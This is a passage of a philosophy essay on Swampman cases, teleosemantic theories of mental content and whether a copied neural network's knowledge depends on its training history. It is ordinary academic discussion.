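# Swampman cases and whether a model's knowledge depends on its training history

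## What it means for a state to be about something

Swampman cases are thought experiments about a thing that has the exact physical structure of a thinking creature but none of its past. The name comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who in 1987 imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally assembling a molecule-for-molecule replica of himself. Some theories of mind hold that a state is about something only because of how it came to exist, which implies that the replica would have no thoughts. Artificial neural networks offer a practical counterpart to the replica. Anyone with the file can copy a trained network exactly, and two networks could in principle contain identical numbers after quite different pasts. Whether two such networks know the same things depends on whether the past determines what a state is about and, separately, whether it determines if a true state counts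 as knowledge.

Philosophers use the word "content" for what a state is about or, more exactly, what it represents as being the case. The state is true if things are that way and false if they aren't. A belief that today is sunny is true on a cold, bright morning. If the same state had instead represented today as hot, it would have been false that morning.

### The frog's signal

Much of the debate about content has centred on frog vision. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres in frogs' optic nerves while using magnets to move small objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere facing the eye. One group of fibres responded to small dark objects that moved against their background. These fibres stayed silent when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. They fired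 strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and moved with it. The experimenters wrote that they were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers".

The fibres also responded to things that weren't bugs, such as a dark disk on a magnet. A frog will leap at a dangled scrap of meat, or at any other small thing that moves like an insect, but it will starve among food that lies still. Philosophers simplify this into a single internal signal that makes the frog snap its tongue, and ask what the signal is about. The fibres in the experiment lie some way upstream of any such signal, but this makes little difference to the argument.

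*Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) discusses a crude causal theory that cannot account for misrepresentation, in which a state has a content that the world fails to match. On this theory, a state R represents that an F is present if and only if, whenever R occurs, the presence of an F caused it. If a drifting speck of dirt sets off the frog's signal, then not every firing is caused by a fly, so the content cannot be "fly". The nearest content that the theory allows is "fly or speck of dirt", which means the frog has made no mistake. The meat and the disk widen the content in the same way, so responding to them is not a mistake either. Jerry Fodor, who pressed this difficulty, called it the disjunction problem, after the "or". It is serious because most philosophers think the possibility of misrepresentation is part of what it is to represent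 something.

How often a signal occurs with something does not settle what the signal means. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) discusses the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. He imagines that they are so jumpy about eagles that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of their eagle calls. The call would then occur with clouds far more often than with eagles. But monkeys that hear it look up, which may save their lives if there is an eagle and is wasted effort if there is only a cloud. This gives some reason to think that the call still means "eagle". Correlation also fails to show which cause in a chain a signal is about. When a frog sees a fly, the fly, the light reflected from it and the pattern on the frog's retina all correlate with the frog's signal, and the retinal pattern does so more closely than the fly.

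Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply Fodor's problem to machine learning. Researchers often compare two networks by checking whether both treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Large networks increasingly agree by this measure, and some researchers have concluded that the networks are converging on a picture of one underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that this agreement does not settle what either network's states represent. They also cite other researchers' mathematical result that the larger a network is, the more chance correlations there are between its internal activity and any property an investigator has in mind.

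### Producers and consumers

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a state's content depends on the functions of the systems that produce and use it. In the frog's case, the visual system is the producer, and the prey-catching system, which turns the head and shoots out the tongue, is the consumer. In Papineau's basic formula, a producer makes a state R, and a consumer whose function is to achieve an end E responds to R with behaviour B. R then means C, the condition that ensures that B achieves E.

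For the frog, R is the signal, B is a snap of the tongue in a certain direction, and E is the capture of an insect. The snap succeeds if there is an insect in that direction, so the signal means that an insect is there. When dirt sets off the signal, the frog goes into the same state and makes the same snap, but there is no insect there, so the signal is false. Dirt is not part of what the signal means, however often it sets off the signal, because a frog gains nothing by catching dirt.

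The formula does not settle exactly what the frog's signal means. Catching an insect leads to swallowing it, digesting it, and eventually to more frogs, so the signal could mean "nutrient source" or even "reproduction enhancer". Papineau answers that each part of an animal has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce. The heart's function is pumping, because if the heart pumps and oxygen still fails to circulate, the fault may lie with the lungs. Similarly, the prey-catching system has done its job once the tongue has the insect, even if the frog then chokes. Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, applies the general idea differently and concludes that the signal means "frog food". Karen Neander looks at the visual system, which produces the signal, and asks what it has the function of responding to. It is not sensitive to nutritional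 value, so on her account the signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing", and a frog that snaps at dirt has represented the dirt correctly even though it gets no food. On her view, a frog misrepresents when, for example, it has brain damage and snaps at the experimenter's hand.

Nobody has settled this disagreement, which is awkward for a theory that is supposed to specify exactly what a state means. But on all three views, a state's content comes from its function, so if its function depends on the past, its content does too.

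### Functions and their past

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Most teleosemanticists explain the difference historically. A historical, or etiological, function is an effect for which selection, or some similar process, favoured or retained a thing in the past. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) roughly defines two ways an item can have a function F. The first is that the item is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists because they did. The second is that the item came from a device that has the function of doing F and normally does so by making items of this sort. The second way allows new kinds of items to have functions. A chameleon may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has turned before, and the shade still has the function of matching the branch the animal sits on, because the mechanism that produced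 it has the function of matching whatever the animal sits on. Thoughts that nobody has had before can get their functions in a similar way.

Appealing to the past helps explain how something can go wrong. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but Millikan argues that pumping is still its function, just as a can opener that cannot open a can is still for opening cans. She contrasts this with Robert Cummins's account, on which a part's function is a capacity that contributes to what the whole system does. On that account, a heart that can no longer pump has also lost the function of pumping, so it can hardly be failing at it. The account also arguably gives clouds the function of making rain. If history sets the standard, the standard remains when the capacity is lost. An account of error in representation needs a standard that a state can fail to meet while remaining the kind of state it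 is.

The definition of function had to be revised to allow for malfunction. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Larry Wright's version from the 1970s says that Z is the function of X if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The first condition rules out malfunction, since a broken X produces no Z, and later writers dropped it. Paul Sheldon Davies has argued that historical accounts still cannot accommodate malfunction. Sullivan-Bissett (2016) tries to answer him in *Malfunction defended*.

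### Weights and copies

An artificial neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Its input is a set of numbers that represent an image or a text. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to the sum and passes on the result. The multipliers are called weights, a term that usually also covers a few added constants. The architecture determines which units connect to which, and together with the weights it determines how the network computes its outputs.

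Training adjusts the weights, which usually start at random values. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. Gradient descent works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

Suppose a network has a single weight and multiplies its input by it. The desired output for an input of 2 is 6, the weight starts at 1, and the loss is the square of the error. The network outputs 2, so the error is 4 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight from 1 to 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the loss is 0.64. A few more steps bring the weight very close to 3. Training a large language model applies the same kind of step to billions of weights at once, over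 an enormous quantity of text. A network's training history consists of the data, the objective, the sequence of updates and the things in the world that the data came from. The finished weights need not reveal this history, since someone could have set the weight to 3 by hand.

A weights file stores each number as a fixed string of bits, so a computer can copy the whole file exactly and check the copy bit by bit. Two machines may round the arithmetic slightly differently when they run the network, but the weights are the same. The closest equivalent in a brain is the strength of the connections between its cells. These strengths are physical quantities in living tissue that keep changing, and no instrument can measure them all, let alone reproduce them elsewhere. Davidson's thought experiment therefore relies on lightning and a miraculous coincidence to create the duplicate.

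A duplicate of a network is another network with the same architecture and weights. Most duplicates are not much like Swampman. If a network has functions in Millikan's sense, a copy plausibly has the same functions if engineers made it because the original performed them well. The difficult cases are duplicates where neither network descends from the other.

### Three claims that cannot all stand

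Suppose a clock stopped at three o'clock yesterday, and someone happens to glance at it at three today. She believes that it is three o'clock, and she is right. If she had looked an hour later, her belief would have had the same content but been false. Most philosophers would deny that she knows the time, because she is right by luck. They use the word "warrant" for whatever must be added to a true belief to make it knowledge. Success in action is different from both truth and warrant, since an action can succeed even when the belief behind it is false. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, falsely believing that there is water in it, and drinks from a pool it comes across on the way.

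So the past could matter to knowledge at two points. It could help to fix content, in which case a thing with the wrong past may have no beliefs at all, true or false. Or it could leave content alone and bear only on warrant, as it seems to with the clock. The puzzle about duplicates arises at the first of these points, and consists of three claims:

1. Duplicates know the same things.
2. Knowing something requires a state with that content.
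3. Content depends on history.

Suppose a trained network knows that Paris is the capital of France, and a duplicate of it arises by accident in the same surroundings. We keep the surroundings the same because many philosophers think, for independent reasons, that they help determine content. If content depends on history as standard teleosemantics says, the duplicate has no state with the content that Paris is the capital of France. It follows from claim 2 that the duplicate does not know this, but from claim 1 that it does. Any two of the claims are consistent, but anyone who holds all three has to give one up.

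Davidson and most teleosemanticists give up claim 1. They accept that a creature could match a thinker molecule for molecule and know nothing, since it would have no contentful states to know anything with. (One can also reject claim 1 without touching content, by holding that duplicates share their true beliefs but not their warrant.)

Defenders of history-free accounts reject claim 3. They hold that two systems alike in present structure and setting have the same content whatever their pasts. Some keep most of teleosemantics and change only its notion of function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Bence Nanay holds roughly that a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness if the trait did it, regardless of the past. Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival, and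 these depend on the past only slightly. Others do without biological functions and equate a belief's truth condition with the circumstances in which acting on it would satisfy the believer's desires.

Someone who gives up claim 2 uses "know" for something that does not involve content in the philosophers' sense, such as a present capacity to produce right answers. Landau and Keren describe a similar habit among engineers, who call a network's useful internal encodings "representations" without asking what fixes their content. This option matters for eliciting latent knowledge, the project of getting a model to report what it knows, because it is not obvious which sense of "know" the project needs.

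## Davidson's Swampman and the theories that deny it thoughts

Davidson told the Swampman story in one paragraph of his 1987 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. Lightning breaks his body down into its elements and turns a nearby dead tree into a replica of him. The replica walks out of the swamp, and nobody can tell it from Davidson. It appears to return his friends' greetings in English, moves into his house and appears to write articles on radical interpretation, his term for working out what people mean without any prior knowledge of their language.

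Davidson still thought that he and the replica differed greatly. The replica cannot recognise his friends, because it has never met them, and it cannot know their names or remember his house. It cannot mean what he meant by "house", because it did not learn the sound in circumstances that would give it that meaning, "or any meaning at all". He concluded that the replica means nothing by the sounds it makes and has no thoughts.

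### A missing education and a missing ancestry

Davidson held that all thought and language must rest somewhere on direct connections with things, which a speaker acquires by encountering things and learning to respond to them. For example, if sightings of the moon, and nothing else, cause someone to hold a certain sentence true, the sentence probably means something like "there's the moon". Not every word needs such a connection, since people can learn the word "moon" without ever seeing the moon. Swampman responds to houses exactly as Davidson did, but no encounter with a house helped him acquire that response.

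Davidson compared thoughts with sunburn. Two patches of skin could be in exactly the same condition, but only the one whose condition the sun caused would be sunburned. Sunburn is still a condition of the skin, and Davidson thought a belief can likewise be a state of someone's brain even though the past helps to make it the belief it is. He added in a footnote that an object created by accident or by design could think, but that Swampman would need time to acquire a suitable history.

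Leclerc (2005), in *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography*, explains Davidson's verdicts with the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's idea that some properties are "rooted" outside the time at which a thing has them. For example, nobody can be divorced, or take a second holiday in Foz do Iguaçu, without having existed earlier. Leclerc says the same of remembering one's father, recognising a friend and knowing the meaning of a word. Remembering and recognising clearly do require a past, and a philosopher who credits Swampman with thoughts can accept that it remembers nothing. But this shows little about content, because Swampman could fail to remember the house and still think, while looking at it, that it is made of wood. Knowing what a word means is more contentious, since one might hold that it takes only the ability to use the word properly, however the speaker acquired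 it.

Leclerc also raises a difficulty for Davidson. Swampman would produce sentences that Davidson never produced, and would apply words appropriately to new situations. We normally explain such speech by what the speaker believes and intends. If Swampman has no beliefs or intentions, something else has to explain why it talks so well. Physiology could in principle explain each movement of its lips, but would not explain what makes its sentences sensible answers to questions.

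Davidson's own theory of interpretation also seems to imply that Swampman has thoughts. According to *Why ‘Swampman’ would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson*, Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig made this objection in 2005. A radical interpreter matches the sentences that a speaker holds true with the circumstances that prompt them, and assumes that the speaker is mostly right. The interpreter doesn't need to know how the speaker learned the words, and would therefore reach the same results for Swampman as for Davidson. Davidson could add a requirement about the speaker's past, but Lepore and Ludwig point out that it would need justification from outside interpretation, and Davidson had treated the interpreter's standpoint as basic.

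Millikan described a similar creature in 1984, three years before Davidson. It is an exact double of the reader, formed by chance from molecules in random motion. She wrote that the double would have no beliefs, intentions, hopes or fears, because its evolutionary history would be wrong. This follows from her account of functions, since the double's mechanisms for forming and using beliefs are not copies of anything.

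Personal development also matters in Millikan's theory. A man's dealings with his wife help make some of his thoughts be about her, and his evolutionary history determines how those dealings have this effect. After ten years of shopping, reading and talking to people, Swampman would have the kind of past that Davidson required, but it would still have no ancestors, so Millikan's reason for denying it thoughts would still apply. Jackman, in *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*, counts Millikan and Neander among the philosophers who deny that time alone would give Swampman thoughts.

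### What Swampman shares with Davidson and not with us

Millikan returned to the case in *On Swampkinds* (1996) and first considered whether the dispute might be verbal. William James once described a camping party who walked round a tree to get a better view of a squirrel, which kept to the far side of the trunk with its belly towards them. They had been north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but never behind it. Anyone who does one usually does the other, so ordinary usage doesn't settle whether the party went round the squirrel.

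A man who thinks about his wife normally has a long line of evolved ancestors and a history of contact with her. He also has a certain wiring in his head, and dispositions that connect his thoughts with her, such as a disposition to form beliefs about her when he sees her. Swampman has the wiring and, it seems, the dispositions, but it has no ancestors and no history with anyone. Perhaps we can simply choose whether to call its states thoughts.

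Millikan first argues that more than a choice of words is at stake. On her view, a science studies real kinds, whose members are alike in many ways for a good reason. A scientist can therefore learn about the whole kind by examining a few members, as a student learns about frogs in general by dissecting one. The reason differs from kind to kind. Samples of gold are alike because they have the same inner constitution. Humans have no such common constitution, since almost every human gene comes in several versions. They are alike because they inherit copies of genes from a common pool, and because selection keeps removing harmful mutations from it.

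Davidson belongs to two real kinds. One is humans, and the other contains only him and Swampman, who are alike because their molecules are arranged in the same way. Someone could infer from examining Swampman that Davidson was tall, could play the piano and spoke French with an accent, but could infer from examining the reader only what is true of humans in general. Davidson shares one kind with Swampman and another with the reader, but Swampman and the reader need not share any. Similarly, a gold ring is both a sample of gold and a piece of jewellery, but this doesn't put gold nuggets in the same kind as pearl necklaces.

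One might object that Swampman has every feature that humans typically have. Millikan discusses the salivation reflex, which humans generally have. Davidson therefore probably has it, and if he does, Swampman probably does too. Millikan accepts this inference from humans to Swampman but denies that it is a generalisation about a single kind. Davidson resembles other humans because of their shared ancestry, and Swampman resembles Davidson because their structure is identical. The only explanation for Swampman's resemblance to humans in general is that somebody imagined a copy of a human.

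A whole population of swamp people would not change this, because each would resemble some particular human and nothing else would unite them. One could also imagine a series of swamp objects running from a swamp person to an elephant or the Eiffel Tower, with each object differing from the last by a molecule. Millikan thinks no boundary in the series would mark off a real kind of swamp people.

She then applies this to belief and desire, which she understands as kinds whose instances are alike for the same sort of historical reason that humans are alike. Swampman has no organs that evolved to form beliefs or remove contradictions, so it cannot use its brain correctly or incorrectly. If its brain would make good soup for cannibals, she writes, making soup is as much the brain's function as thinking. Without a standard of correct use, Swampman thinks neither truly nor falsely, and Millikan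 concludes that it does not think at all.

Karen Neander made a related point with a swampcow, a duplicate of a cow that comes together by accident. Biologists classify animals by descent, so a swampcow is not a cow. Neander held that philosophers should not change the biologists' definition, but Millikan asked what difference it makes whether we follow biologists' usage. The comparison also helps only if "belief", like "cow", is defined by history. A swampcow would weigh as much as a cow, since weight does not depend on ancestry, and someone who thinks content does not depend on history can say that representing something is more like having a certain weight than like being a cow.

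Millikan's first argument has a similar weakness. It may show that Swampman falls outside human psychology, if that science studies one species with one ancestry. But teleosemanticists attribute content to the frog's signal and the monkey's alarm call, so having content cannot require being human. To exclude Swampman, they need a kind that includes frogs, monkeys and humans, and a reason why only things with the right past can belong to it.

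### Lookalikes, disguises and mechanical rabbits

Millikan's second argument concerns reference, the relation between a thought and the particular thing or sort of thing it is about. She argues that dispositions to interact with the environment cannot even narrow down what a thought refers to unless history determines which interactions count. Swampman lives on Earth, near Davidson's wife, and is disposed to form certain thoughts when she appears. But Swampman has no past, so in Millikan's view these dispositions are not enough to make the thoughts about Davidson's wife.

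She begins with Swampman's actual encounters. It may have a state that corresponds to Davidson's thought of molybdenum but never come across the metal. It may also make mistakes. Suppose it sees a woman in the garden, takes her for Davidson's wife and never discovers that she was the wife's sister, Elise. If the state is a thought about the wife, this encounter should not make it a thought about Elise as well. The things that actually set off Swampman's states are therefore a poor guide to what those states are about.

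So we have to consider what Swampman would do in situations that never arise. We cannot include every possible situation, because then his actual surroundings would make no difference, and they were meant to explain why he thinks about things on Earth. We need a rule that uses the actual world to select which possible situations count. Millikan considers several such rules.

We might allow only situations that involve things that really exist, but we would still have to decide how much those things can change or move. Davidson's wife could put on a disguise designed to prevent him from ever recognising her, or growers could develop oblong, orange apples and destroy all the other varieties. Swampman would not respond to the disguised woman or the new apples in its usual way. If we allow existing things to be rearranged in any way, whether Swampman's thoughts are about Davidson's friends may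 depend on whether the friends have convincing lookalikes in Australia, since Swampman would respond to the lookalikes in the same way if they came to Berkeley. We could exclude people who are too far away to meet, but we would then have to decide whether people in Australia are still too far away if Swampman wins the lottery and flies there.

What lies between Swampman and the object matters too. If Swampman is short-sighted, we would presumably allow it glasses, but it's less clear whether we should also allow it a telescope, an electron microscope or a brain scanner with an instruction manual. Other equipment produces illusions. Swampman would also have its rabbit thoughts at a Disneyland testing ground for mechanical rabbits and at a convention of magicians. If those situations count, mechanical rabbits set off the thought as reliably as live ones.

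The natural answer is to consider only normal conditions, which would exclude a Disneyland testing ground, but this requires specifying what the conditions are normal for. Millikan thinks that most talk of dispositions in this area depends on this unstated restriction to normal conditions. If we mean conditions that are usual for humans, such as standing on the ground in air at about one atmosphere of pressure, we are referring to the actual history of a species to which Swampman does not belong. This also doesn't help with the rabbits, since a visitor to the testing ground is standing on the ground and breathing air.

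We might instead mean conditions that are normal for an individual's own abilities. Millikan can tell beeches from elms at some distance, but has more difficulty telling elms from ash trees. She can tell a viola from a violin at close range, but not by sight from thirty feet. These differences come from her training. We could look back at the circumstances in which Davidson acquired each of his concepts, but not at Swampman's, because it never acquired its concepts. Millikan concludes that if Davidson's thoughts refer to things, this must be partly because of their history.

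She admits that her reasoning shifts the burden of proof, which is "not the best way of arguing". She has shown that several obvious rules fail, but not that every rule must. She also doubts that averages over Davidson's past would give the right notion of normal conditions, so history gives an answer only when combined with her own theory of functions.

### Fodor's nearby possibilities

Fodor offered a rule of the kind Millikan asks for. In a 1994 book that Jackman quotes, he took the unbiased intuition to be that Swampman thinks many of the things Davidson does, such as that it's Wednesday and that water is wet. Fodor held that, roughly, a thought means whatever would cause it in nearby possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been that differ only slightly from how things are. Water has never caused Swampman's "water" thoughts, but it would cause them in those worlds,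 so by this rule they are about water.

Counting only nearby possible worlds deals with some of Millikan's examples. A world in which growers have replaced every apple with an oblong, orange variety is very different from ours, so Swampman's failure to recognise the new fruit doesn't matter. The same goes for a world where an illusionist keeps Swampman's brain in a vat. But some deceptive situations are close to the actual world. Suppose Swampman comes to a fork in the road outside the swamp, with a field of rabbits to the left and a field of mechanical rabbits to the right, and turns left. The world in which it turns right is about as close to the actual one as any other, and there the mechanical rabbits cause its rabbit thought. On Fodor's rough rule, the thought then means "rabbit or mechanical rabbit". This is the disjunction problem, which Fodor had raised against other people's theories.

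Fodor's earlier work on the disjunction problem contains a possible answer. He proposed that the causes of false thoughts depend on the causes of true ones. Mechanical rabbits set off the thought of a rabbit only because live rabbits do, so if live rabbits stopped setting it off, mechanical ones would too. Live rabbits would still set it off if mechanical ones stopped, and Fodor used this asymmetry to exclude mechanical rabbits from the thought's content. This dependence is plausible for Davidson, who learned about rabbits from rabbits and would be fooled by an imitation because it resembles them. For Swampman, live and mechanical rabbits have the same effect on the same visual system, and it is hard to see what would make either effect depend on the other when he has never met a rabbit of either kind.

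Fodor's view also has an awkward consequence in Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, which many philosophers accept. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid people there call "water" is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H2O. Putnam held that an Earthling's word "water" refers to H2O and that the same word refers to XYZ when used by an exactly similar person on Twin Earth, even if neither of them knows any chemistry. Suppose the two people swap places overnight without noticing. The Earthling now lives among lakes of XYZ, which would cause "water" thoughts in all the nearby possible worlds. According to Jackman, Fodor has to accept that Davidson means the same by his words as his counterpart on Twin Earth, or at least the same as the counterpart would mean immediately after a switch. It seems more natural that a traveller who has just arrived still means what he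 meant at home.

Jackman tries to keep both intuitions by letting past use and present dispositions both help determine what a word means, with past use having more weight when there is any. The traveller has applied "water" to H2O for years, and this outweighs his readiness to apply it to XYZ. Swampman has no past use to compete with its dispositions, so its "water" means water from the start. On this view, Davidson went wrong by treating a creature with no history as if it had a history of dealings with nothing. Jackman's defence is that we often work out what someone means by a word now from how they use it later, and Swampman will go on to use "water" of water.

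Jackman accepts that a Swampman's surroundings limit what it can think about. If a second Swampman had appeared 20,000 years ago on an uninhabited planet, it would never have come across anything from Davidson's life. Jackman doubts that it could think about Memphis, but he thinks it could think about houses and toasters, because a thing is a toaster because of what people use it for, whatever it is made of. It's not obvious that this creature's later behaviour would ever distinguish thoughts about toasters from thoughts about some other warm metal box.

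Millikan's argument therefore raises a real problem for Fodor's simple rule, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one she draws. If dispositions do not distinguish live rabbits from good imitations, Swampman's thought may be about small hopping things that look like rabbits. That is less definite than Davidson's thought, but it is still about something. Teleosemanticists disagree about what the frog's signal means, and none of them infers from this that it means nothing.

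### Success without a past

Other history-free accounts are based on when a state's effects would be useful. One is success semantics, which ties a belief's truth to whether acting on it would satisfy the believer's desires. Frank Ramsey suggested it in 1927 and J. T. Whyte developed it in 1990. Its defenders avoid appealing to what desires evolved for by saying that a desire is for the outcome that typically results from it and makes it go away.

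Suppose Swampman is in a state that makes it look for something to drink, and that goes away when it drinks water. Suppose a second state, together with the first, makes it kneel and drink from a pool. Drinking from the pool removes the first state only if the pool contains water. So the first state is a desire for water, and the second is a belief that the pool contains water. Neither conclusion depends on Swampman's past, and the belief would be false if the pool contained paraffin.

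The account also distinguishes rabbits from mechanical rabbits, at least for a hungry Swampman. If it catches a mechanical one, it will still be hungry, so the belief that led to the chase was false. Distinguishing particular people is harder. If Swampman wants to see Davidson's wife and a perfect lookalike comes to the door, the desire goes away just as it would if she had come. Papineau makes roughly the same distinction when he states the case against his own theory. He allows that a duplicate of himself might not represent his wife or Nelson's Column, but says it would seem odd to deny that the duplicate could represent the wetness of the water it was standing in.

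The word "typically" brings back part of Millikan's problem. A blow to the head would also end thirst, but nobody wants to say that thirst is a desire for one. For ordinary people, we can answer that drinking usually ends thirst and blows to the head rarely do. But Swampman has just appeared and has never been thirsty before, so we have to consider what would usually happen to it in its present surroundings, and say how far those surroundings extend. For water and food, the answer hardly varies with where we draw the boundary, so the difficulty is smaller here than it was for Fodor.

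Success semantics applies only to creatures with beliefs and desires. Nanay's non-historical functions, and similar ones that Marshall Abrams has defended, also cover simpler animals. If lightning produced a swampfrog, its tongue would have the function of catching insects, because catching them would help keep the frog alive. The signal that triggers the tongue would therefore mean that an insect was there, and would be false when a speck of dirt set it off. This also answers the question about the soup, because Swampman's brain helps him survive by guiding his movements and wouldn't help him survive by feeding cannibals.

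Papineau accepts that these rivals explain behaviour as well as standard teleosemantics does. If we know that the frog's signal makes it snap in a certain direction, we can predict what the frog will do, and if we know that the signal is true when an insect is there, we can predict when the frog will get food. We can find this second pattern as easily in a swampfrog. Defenders of history-free accounts can still say that natural selection produced the frog's visual system, but they regard selection as a cause of representation, not part of what representation consists in.

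### Schulte's objection

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemanticists usually mean to describe the real nature of mental states, and do not usually claim that evolution is part of the everyday concept of belief. Someone can recognise water without knowing what it is, and the same may be true of beliefs. People identified water by its look, its taste and its presence in rivers before chemists discovered that it was H2O. A liquid with all these features but a different composition would not be water. Teleosemanticists say that Swampman similarly has the familiar signs of thought without its underlying nature. Papineau argued in 2001 that such cases do not threaten their theory if they are merely imagined.

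Some philosophers have doubted whether Swampman is possible. Millikan reports a biologist's complaint that large molecules such as haemoglobin do not form when their parts collide, because they need a long series of reactions in the right order. She wonders whether Davidson's decomposition could instead run backwards, which the laws of physics seem to permit. But a Swampman formed this way would also run backwards, with cells that grew younger and memories of what it was about to do. These are problems with the lightning story, whereas the history-free rival theories need only the idea of two things with the same structure and different pasts.

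In 2020 Peter Schulte, though sympathetic to teleosemantics, objected that the comparison with water fails. People had to discover both that water is H2O and that it is the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth's surface, but only the first is a fact about what water is. According to Schulte, this is because water's composition explains the features by which we recognise it, while its coverage of the Earth does not. For example, the arrangement and behaviour of H2O molecules explain why water is liquid at room temperature.

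Schulte then asks which side of this contrast a history of selection falls on. Suppose everyday thinking identifies beliefs purely by their causes and effects. The belief that it is raining is then the state that rain typically causes and that typically makes people take umbrellas. In the actual world, every state that plays such a role may well have a history of selection. But the physical properties of the brain explain how the state plays its role today, and Swampman's brain has the same properties. A history of selection would then be like water's covering 71 per cent of the Earth, in that it is true of beliefs but not essential to them.

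He proposed to save teleosemantics by adding to the everyday role the idea that beliefs are correct or incorrect, and he suggested that a history of selection does explain this. Papineau is doubtful. If calling a belief incorrect means that the believer ought not to have it, selection cannot explain that. Evolution may have designed our knuckles for hitting people, but it doesn't follow that we ought to hit anyone. If it only means that the belief falls short of some standard, as wearing socks with sandals does in certain circles, then history-free accounts already supply a standard, because they distinguish true beliefs from false ones. And if it means that the belief fails to do what evolution designed it for, defenders of history-free accounts will deny that everyday thinking about belief includes this idea.

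### Papineau's reply

Papineau replied in 2022 that the nature of a kind should explain why certain features occur together in all its members, whereas Schulte wanted it to explain how each individual state does what it does. Water, for example, has a characteristic density and electrical conductivity. Neither causes the other, so something else must explain why they always occur together. The explanation is water's molecular structure, which is internal to every sample.

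Members of other kinds resemble each other because of their history. All copies of *Moby Dick* contain the same words because printers copied them from one original. Tigers are alike because they descend from the same founding population. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have acute senses, an ability to swoop, and large mouths or beaks because similar selection pressures acted separately on animals that caught insects in the air, not because they inherited these traits from a common ancestor. Papineau treats these flying insect-eaters as a kind and their shared selection pressures as its essence.

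He argues that representation is also a kind of this sort. Representational systems in different animals share at least five features. Each has a producer of internal states and a consumer that responds to them. It usually has a range of related states, as when a frog has different signals for insects in different places. It can detect the same thing under varying conditions, so a monkey can identify a leopard from several angles or when it is partly hidden by a branch. It works in stages, for example by representing edges and distances before whole shapes. The animal also adjusts its responses through learning.

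A system with one of these features tends to have the others. Papineau explains this by selection, which repeatedly favoured animals that were better at fitting their behaviour to their circumstances. Common descent does not explain it, because such systems have evolved many times. Sophisticated eyes alone have appeared independently in dozens of lineages. Papineau concludes that something is a representational system if and only if selection has shaped it to fit behaviour to circumstances. Swampman has all five features but no history of selection, so on his account it represents nothing.

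This reply answers Schulte's objection as it stands. The nature of a kind does not have to lie inside its members, and a shared history can explain why frogs, bees and monkeys have arrived at such similar arrangements, which no single brain could explain. The reply also supplies what Millikan's first argument lacked, a kind that extends across species and whose nature includes a history.

Its bearing on a single duplicate is much less clear. Papineau himself distinguishes between general and particular coincidences. If two men happen to wear shirts of the same colour one day, nobody needs to explain it, but if they always do, there must be a reason. Swampman is a particular coincidence. Its five features occur together because lightning happened to reproduce an arrangement that selection had produced elsewhere. Papineau's explanation of the general pattern is just as good whether or not Swampman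 represents anything, so we can accept it without excluding Swampman. To exclude Swampman, we also have to accept that whatever explains why a kind's features go together determines what belongs to the kind.

This extra principle is plausible for tigers but less so for aerial insectivores. Suppose lightning produces a duplicate of a swallow, which lives for years by catching flies in the air. Papineau is committed to saying that it isn't an aerial insectivore. Biologists would have good reason to leave it out of a study of convergent evolution, but someone who wanted to know what was eating the flies would have no reason to exclude it.

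Richmond, in *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, agrees with teleosemanticists that we cannot show what representation is by assuming that Swampman is an example of it. He uses the case to find out which facts scientists rely on when they explain behaviour by representations. Suppose one laboratory receives Davidson and another receives Swampman, and neither knows which it has. Each studies its subject's memory and navigation with the usual behavioural tests and brain recordings, and models how the brain performs these tasks. Richmond argues that the two models would predict behaviour equally well and be equally useful to a doctor. He compares taking away the subject's history with removing part of an animal's brain to see whether the animal can still perform a task. If taking away the history makes no difference to the explanation, the explanation probably did not depend on it.

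A teleosemanticist can correctly reply that researchers in these laboratories would not discover why representational systems are alike in so many species, but that is a different question. Papineau concedes that histories of selection may add little to our understanding of how representation works now, and that analysing it with non-historical functions can be perfectly productive. His principle about kinds implies that Swampman has no beliefs. Someone who rejects the principle can say that Swampman believes the pool contains water, and will predict when it will kneel down and whether it will get a drink just as well as someone who accepts it.

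## A trained language model and what its training could give it

Millikan holds that Swampman has no thoughts because it has no ancestors. A language model, a network that estimates what comes next in a text, has no ancestors either. It may get some functions from the engineers who make it, as a can opener does, but natural selection never acted on its internal states. On other historical accounts, learning within a single lifetime can give a state content, and a language model has at least been through something that engineers call learning.

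### Content from learning

On Fred Dretske's first account, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a state carries the information that a robin is present only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of a robin is 1. Information in this sense can't be false but content can, so Dretske tied a state's content to the information it carried while the learner was acquiring it. Suppose a teacher shows a child various birds and corrects her mistakes until a certain state occurs in her only when she sees a robin. The state keeps its content after the lessons end, so if a toy robin sets it off a year later, she has made a mistake.

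Fodor objected that the toy would also have set off the state during the lessons, if the teacher had brought it along. So even then, the state carried only the information that a robin or a toy was present, and the disjunction problem returns. The objection also applies to a network, even though engineers stop changing its weights on a particular day and a child's education has no definite end, because it concerns what the state would have responded to during learning.

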